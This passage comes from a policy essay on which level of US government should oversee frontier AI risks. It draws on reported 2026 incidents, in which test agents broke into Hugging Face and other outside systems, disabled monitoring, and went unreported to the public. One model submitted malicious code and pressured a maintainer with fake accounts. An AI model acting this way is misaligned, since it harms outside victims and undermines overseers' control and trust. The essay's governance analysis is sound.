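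METR acknowledged another limit on its independence. It did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but might be less skilled at reading thousands of pages of agent records.

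In Bovens's terms, METR could question OpenAI only on subjects OpenAI had accepted, and could not impose a penalty. Its report could still damage the company's reputation, and it gave lawmakers facts they would otherwise have lacked. In late July, about a month before publishing the report, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

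### What officials did once the public knew

Many officials responded after July 21. Attorneys general from 15 states, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The letter did not have the force of a court order. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the letter and calls the model "released", although OpenAI had used its main model only internally.

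In early September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI to hand over internal communications and technical records by October 1. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley accused the company of giving its outside investigators too little information. It is not clear what OpenAI gave Hawley.

The federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the case poorly. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring such a charge under the present law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that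 a company can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. A country with one government would face the same difficulty if its hacking law required intent.

Public accounts of the break-in mention no federal order to OpenAI. In California, Newsom told state agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026)). Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Their three states are the ones with frontier laws, so the request for a voluntary pact suggests they did not expect those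 laws to be enough.

Officials acted without waiting for each other after the break-in, much as federal and state regulators both acted after the 911 outage. Buzbee's theory applies better to the months before July, when a dangerous test had no public victim and an official could have expected little credit for investigating it.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless in discounting signs that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

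Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents or similar ones at Meta. If nobody was injured and the models hid nothing from Anthropic, none of the four reportable categories would apply. But Anthropic made the finding about concealment, so the company's judgement largely determined whether it had to report to the state. It is unclear what Anthropic told any government in private.

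The same gap in the law explains this case, and merging the state and federal governments would not have closed it. But the incidents also suggest a drawback of having no common place to report. Several developers had similar failures within a few months, and each could see only its own. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. A body that received reports from every developer might have noticed the pattern before July. It could be a federal body, or a state office that received reports from the other states.

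### A government as the tester

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had an incident during one of its tests in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted.

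The public knew by mid-August that the institute had been involved in some kind of incident, because OpenAI had said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The detailed account followed in October.

Because the institute ran the test itself, it did not have to rely on a developer's report and could repeat the scenario. When it told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Officials who rely on a company's summary cannot check an explanation this way.

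But direct access to the model did not prevent the incident. The institute's test gave the model internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the national government was closely involved in the cause. The institute then investigated its own test, and Anthropic published a separate assessment in October that called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither body was independent of the incident. The institute belongs to a government department whose minister answers to Parliament, so Parliament at least has a clear person to question.

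California was probably not entitled to a report on this incident either, although Anthropic is based there, because the state's SB 53 covers deception of the developer and the model deceived an outside programmer. If CAISI, the US federal testing office, had a similar accident, state officials would have no right to be told about it.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's four incidents | UK institute's test |
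|---|---|---|---|
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 | Anthropic, from July 30 to September 9 | The institute gave a detailed account in October |
| Report due to California | No, according to the state, though this is arguable | No, according to Mission Local | Probably not |
| Report to a government | OpenAI says it contacted authorities, but not publicly which or when | Unclear | A government body ran the test |
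| Who investigated | OpenAI, METR and later California's attorney general | Anthropic | The institute and Anthropic |
| Known government orders | A California subpoena for information | None | None |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company and the foundation behind it in San Francisco. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

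The suit makes two claims, neither of which depends on whether the break-in was reportable under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

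The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the known victims were a few companies and their users, and much of the danger lies in what might happen next. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own record of the warnings between May and July should help the state argue this.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that OpenAI handled its own warnings well.

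The investigation has already produced information that the reporting law did not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

A court could also order OpenAI to change its practices, which California's emergency office cannot do. The fines may matter less. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so 80 incidents counted as one violation each would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

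The suit came four months after the break-in, and a judge may take years to decide it. If the agents had attacked a power grid, a later court order would have done little to undo the harm. A lawsuit can prevent harm only if developers expect to be sued and take more care beforehand. The suit also holds only the company to account and leaves open whether any government should have acted sooner.

In 2025 Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", but it is not publicly known what the office learned about OpenAI's testing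 before July. The agreement binds only OpenAI, so it gives California no similar authority over other developers.

The suit could also make companies more secretive. Bonta's case draws partly on problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, such as agents that had disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Requiring every developer to report loss of control, even when nobody is hurt, would reduce that disadvantage.

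## Which level is best placed to see and act on which risk

California is suing OpenAI under state law, while no federal agency has clear power over the kind of test that went wrong. Some scholars think states should stay out of such matters, and others want to give them a permanent role. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether Congress will act, and partly because they have different risks in mind.

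### Federal primacy for frontier models

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" with the national government.

Frazier's main reason is that a developer trains one model for everyone. A farmer can build new pens to satisfy California's rules on pork, but he calls training a second frontier model for one state "a billion dollar undertaking". A state rule that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model for the whole country. People in other states may get it later or pay more for it, and they cannot vote out the legislators responsible.

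Frazier would still let states regulate how people use AI within their borders, such as through rules on deceptive practices and state agencies' purchases. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, Nicastro (2025) quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, making the same objection more briefly: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment".

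In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) argues that courts should strike down state laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs one rule, or hinder federal projects, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. He cites *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train, although no federal law set the length of trains. Frazier believes New York's RAISE Act fails the same test. He accepts that striking down a state law may leave a market with no statute.

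Frazier's argument is strong against a state that dictates how to train a model, but much weaker against the laws now in force. The RAISE Act mostly requires publication and reporting, which a developer can do without training a different model for each state. Frazier also quotes a 1981 Supreme Court opinion under which some burdens from state safety rules "must be tolerated" where Congress has set no standard. He presents his doctrine as the start of an inquiry, and no court has adopted it under the name he gives it.

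His point about consent also applies when nobody regulates. A Texan harmed by a model trained in California has no more say over it if California's legislature does nothing than if it passes a law. That person would have a vote on the matter only if the rule were federal.

### States as interim regulators

David Beier, once Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser, agrees with much of this. In *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, he gives the federal government the main role in national security, cybersecurity and preventing biological and chemical attacks. He disagrees with Frazier about what should happen until Congress acts.

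Beier considers California's SB 53 a good start and prefers it to voluntary standards because it has the force of law. He calls such state laws "temporary" and would let a "directionally similar" federal law replace them. An executive order could not replace them. States would permanently keep their authority over electricity rates, water and ordinary legal claims such as fraud and negligence.

The phrase "directionally similar" is vague. A federal law that required the same reports but had weaker penalties might qualify, although Beier wants rules that companies cannot ignore.

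How long the interim would last depends on Congress. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. According to Stan, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

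The November election somewhat improved the prospects for Senate action on AI. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress.

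Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In July, before the election, Bullock, who favours dividing authority step by step, called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift", according to *What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office. A federal law in 2027 is possible but far from certain, so removing state authority before one passes would be risky.

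### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Alan Shark, a public policy scholar at George Mason University, wants the federal government to share authority permanently with states and localities. In Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap*, he proposes federal minimum standards for testing, incident reporting and liability. States and localities could go further on subjects such as civil rights, consumer protection and elections. Common definitions and documents would let a company prove its compliance once and use the same evidence everywhere. Shark worries most that a weak or outdated national standard "becomes a ceiling rather than a floor", and that companies will then cite it in their defense.

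Shark and Frazier are closer than they might seem, because both would let states regulate many uses of AI, and Shark's list of subjects for stricter state rules does not mention catastrophic risk. The harder question is whether states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal government for the models themselves.

The choice of level should depend on what the rule requires. If federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours and a state requires one within 24, a developer can comply with both by sending both governments the same report within 24 hours, without changing its model. A federal minimum therefore adds little burden for developers when it covers reporting, audits or whistleblower protection.

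Model approval and design, by contrast, are better decided once, at the national level. Suppose each of the fifty states could block a release, and each had a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless model. If they decided independently, at least one would object 92% of the time. A single objection from a large state might persuade the developer to change the model for everyone, which is the outcome Frazier fears.

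The FRONTIER Act as introduced almost reverses this, because it limits state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, where stricter rules do the least damage to other states. Its wording leaves unclear whether existing state laws would survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would give the text more weight than the summary, but the sponsors' intention in July was fairly clear. Trahan's November revisions would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

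The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The U.S. House text gives the Commerce Department 180 days to open a channel for incident reports and gives large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the state laws lapsed as soon as the bill passed, there could be six months when no American government was entitled to an incident report.

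Opponents of a floor doubt that states have the expertise to use the information they receive. California sends incident reports to an emergency office rather than to specialists in testing models. But federal expertise is also limited. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised the bill's outside evaluators as a quick way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles", according to Representative Trahan's office. Much of the relevant expertise is at developers and small organisations such as METR, and a state with enough money could hire from the same pool. It could not buy classified intelligence, which is the federal government's more lasting advantage.

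State reporting laws also have support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Local authority over land, water and power

The usual argument for local control is that residents know about the noise, traffic and wells in their area. Shark argues more broadly that when AI harms people, "the fastest and most tangible accountability often happens locally". Beier argues that states have decades of experience with power and water through their utility commissions and environmental agencies, and that federal preemption would waste that experience.

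Some members of Congress want to support this authority without taking it over. Senator Hickenlooper thinks data centers should pay for their own grid upgrades (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, criticizes companies for leaving communities with the cost of higher energy and water demand, and calls for more transparency.

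Frazier objects that zoning was a local matter only while its effects were local. He cites drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf region as a sign that where data centers are located can affect national security. He argues that if the country needs more of them at home, it cannot let hundreds of counties ban them.

Whether he is right depends on whether local refusals reduce the country's total computing power or merely move it elsewhere in the country. The estimates of disrupted projects do not show which is happening, so the case for overriding counties is weak so far. It would be stronger if many states followed New York in pausing large sites.

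### Seven risks compared

The table shows how each risk stood in late 2026. It covers only binding powers, so it leaves out the informal pressure federal officials can put on developers.

| Risk | Who learns first | Who can interpret it | Who can compel a change | How far the harm spreads | Who answers for inaction | Best placed to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack capability | Developer | Developer, NSA, CAISI | No government has a clear power before harm occurs | Worldwide | No agency clearly | Federal |
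| Help with biological weapons | Developer; perhaps a DNA supplier or inspector | CAISI and federal biologists | Nobody for the model; several bodies for some laboratories | Worldwide | No agency clearly | Federal for models, all levels for laboratories |
| Loss of control during internal use | Developer, or the victim | Developer and a few outside researchers | A court, if a state sues | Anywhere online | No agency clearly | Federal, with copies of reports to states |
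| Theft of model weights | Developer or an intelligence agency | Federal security agencies | California, if a developer breaks its own security framework | Worldwide and hard to reverse | Federal agencies, in part | Federal |
| Grid strain | Utility | Utility and state regulator | State regulators; federal ones for interstate transmission | Across a region | Mostly state regulators | State, with federal rules between states |
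| Pollution and water use | Residents and permit agencies | State and local agencies | Those agencies, the EPA and courts | Mostly nearby, sometimes in the next state | State and local officials | State and local, above a federal minimum |
| Harm to individual users | Users and their families | Courts and consumer protection offices | State attorneys general and courts | One person at a time, in every state | State officials and courts | State, with shared complaint data |

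Loss of control during internal use is the hardest case. Neither federal testing before release nor California's periodic summaries would reliably reveal a problem like OpenAI's in time.

Whoever leads on this risk needs the right to question engineers and read records while a test is still running. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about internal use. One federal team could compare several developers and notice a failure they share. Until Congress creates such a team, California is the most plausible substitute because several leading developers are based there.

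Federal agencies are better placed than states to lead on stolen model weights, since the thief may be a foreign government. An intelligence agency might also discover a theft before the company does, much as CISA first detected Salt Typhoon on federal networks. But the agency might stay silent to protect its sources, in which case California could not learn that a developer had broken its security promises. Federal agencies should therefore have to promptly tell the developer and at least one state official with a security clearance.

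No level of government can deal with biological weapons alone. Frazier cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that technical safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons rest on unfounded assumptions. If those safeguards fail, DNA suppliers and local inspectors matter more. The bill that followed the Reedley case would help the inspectors, whatever Congress decides about AI models.

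Rare harms to individuals are easy to miss in one state's records. Suppose a chatbot seriously injures one user in a million each year and 200 million Americans use it. There would be about 200 cases a year nationwide, an average of four per state, and a small state might have none. Each attorney general could reasonably conclude that the few cases in their state were unrelated. A shared database would let them see the pattern while leaving the lawsuits with the states. Senator Blackburn's office describes a bill that would involve both federal and state attorneys general in enforcement.

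### Risks that cross national borders

Four of the seven risks can easily reach other countries. OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May 2026, and a thief could run stolen weights anywhere. American states cannot make treaties, so only the federal government can bind the United States to share warnings with other countries.

The European Commission currently has a stronger legal right to information about American models than any US federal agency does. If the Commission found a danger in one of them, it could restrict sales in Europe, but it could not stop the developer from using the model internally in California.

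If a foreign developer, such as one in China, published the weights of a dangerous model, no American court could recall the copies. Federal officials could negotiate, warn companies and help them fix their software, but hospitals and local utilities would still have to protect their own systems. To do that, they would need quick federal warnings more than new authority.

Governments also have trouble comparing what they know. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and US states broadly agree on some parts of frontier regulation but differ on key definitions and on which models to cover. An event may be reportable in the EU but not in California, so governments would need a common definition before agreeing to exchange reports.

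### What the proposed repairs would mend

Five changes could connect the levels of government better. None would by itself make developers report more incidents or create a power to stop a model. The changes would help most alongside a broader reporting duty, because a better channel is of little use if developers send no reports through it.

Counties and utilities know where large data centers are and how much power they use, but no federal office collects this information for safety purposes. They could fill this gap by sending permit data to a federal office on a short form for every site above 50 megawatts. The form would not show what anyone trains at a site unless it included a question about training.

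The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order state or local officials to run a federal programme, so the simplest solution would be to make the developer file the form, or states could require their own counties to forward the data. The paperwork would be cheap, but a national list of AI sites would also be useful to an attacker, so officials would have to protect it. Developers that use code names and nondisclosure agreements would probably object. Warner's proposed disclosure bill for data center tax breaks could supply part of the same information.

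A single federal office could take local officials' inquiries about AI risks. Shark imagines residents asking "Who do we call?" after an AI system harms them. Local officials have the same problem, as Reedley's did when they tried to reach the CDC. If each of the roughly 3,000 counties sent one inquiry every two years, the office would receive about six per working day, which a small staff could handle.

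The FRONTIER Act already includes a partial version of such an office. Any member of the public could confidentially report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the Under Secretary would be required to review only the reports from developers and could ignore the rest. Requiring the Under Secretary to answer every public official's report in writing would fix this at little cost. The FBI and CISA might resist a new office that duplicated their work, and the office would receive many false alarms.

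**Two-way sharing of incident reports** would address cases where a state has a warning that federal testers need, or federal testers have one that a state needs. The FRONTIER Act would provide only part of this, because states would still not receive the results of classified federal tests.

The main drawback of sharing sensitive reports widely is the risk of leaks. If each office had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a year, sharing it with four offices would create about a 4% chance of a leak that year. Sharing it with 51 would raise that to about 40%. Developers would object in order to protect their trade secrets, and intelligence agencies to protect their sources. A sensible compromise would be to send all states a short warning and send the full report only to those with a specific reason to act on it.

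The FRONTIER Act would let states enforce federal standards, so a state could sue even if federal prosecutors ignored a violation. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. As with food labels, states could not correct a federal standard that was too weak.

A state suit that had to wait for a federal one could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement, however, might end the state suit permanently. Companies would object to facing fifty possible plaintiffs with different readings of the same rule. Supporters of state authority would object that enforcing a federal ceiling is a poor substitute for passing stricter state laws.

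Naming one lead agency as responsible would make it harder for governments to wait for each other, as Buzbee expects them to, and would give legislators someone to question afterwards. But everyone else may become less watchful, so a poorly run agency could fail unnoticed.

Even if lawmakers and officials agreed that one agency should lead, they would still have to decide which one. In the June version of their bill, Trahan and Obernolte had developers report incidents to CAISI, according to Representative Trahan's office. The July version created the Under Secretary instead. Blackburn's bill would put a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced system until they had complied. The June executive order gave the NSA a leading role. In September, Senate negotiators were also arguing over who should run the tests.

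The FRONTIER Act would split the lead role within one department, because the Under Secretary would receive the warnings but only the Secretary could suspend a model. The Secretary would also choose the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. Hickenlooper has proposed a Senate select committee on AI, to which both officials could regularly answer. Existing committees may resist losing some of their jurisdiction, although he says the new one would complement their work.

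Congress could name a lead authority without taking emergency powers away from the others, as the FRONTIER Act would do within the federal government. The lead would have to respond to every serious warning, and the other authorities could still act if it failed to respond.
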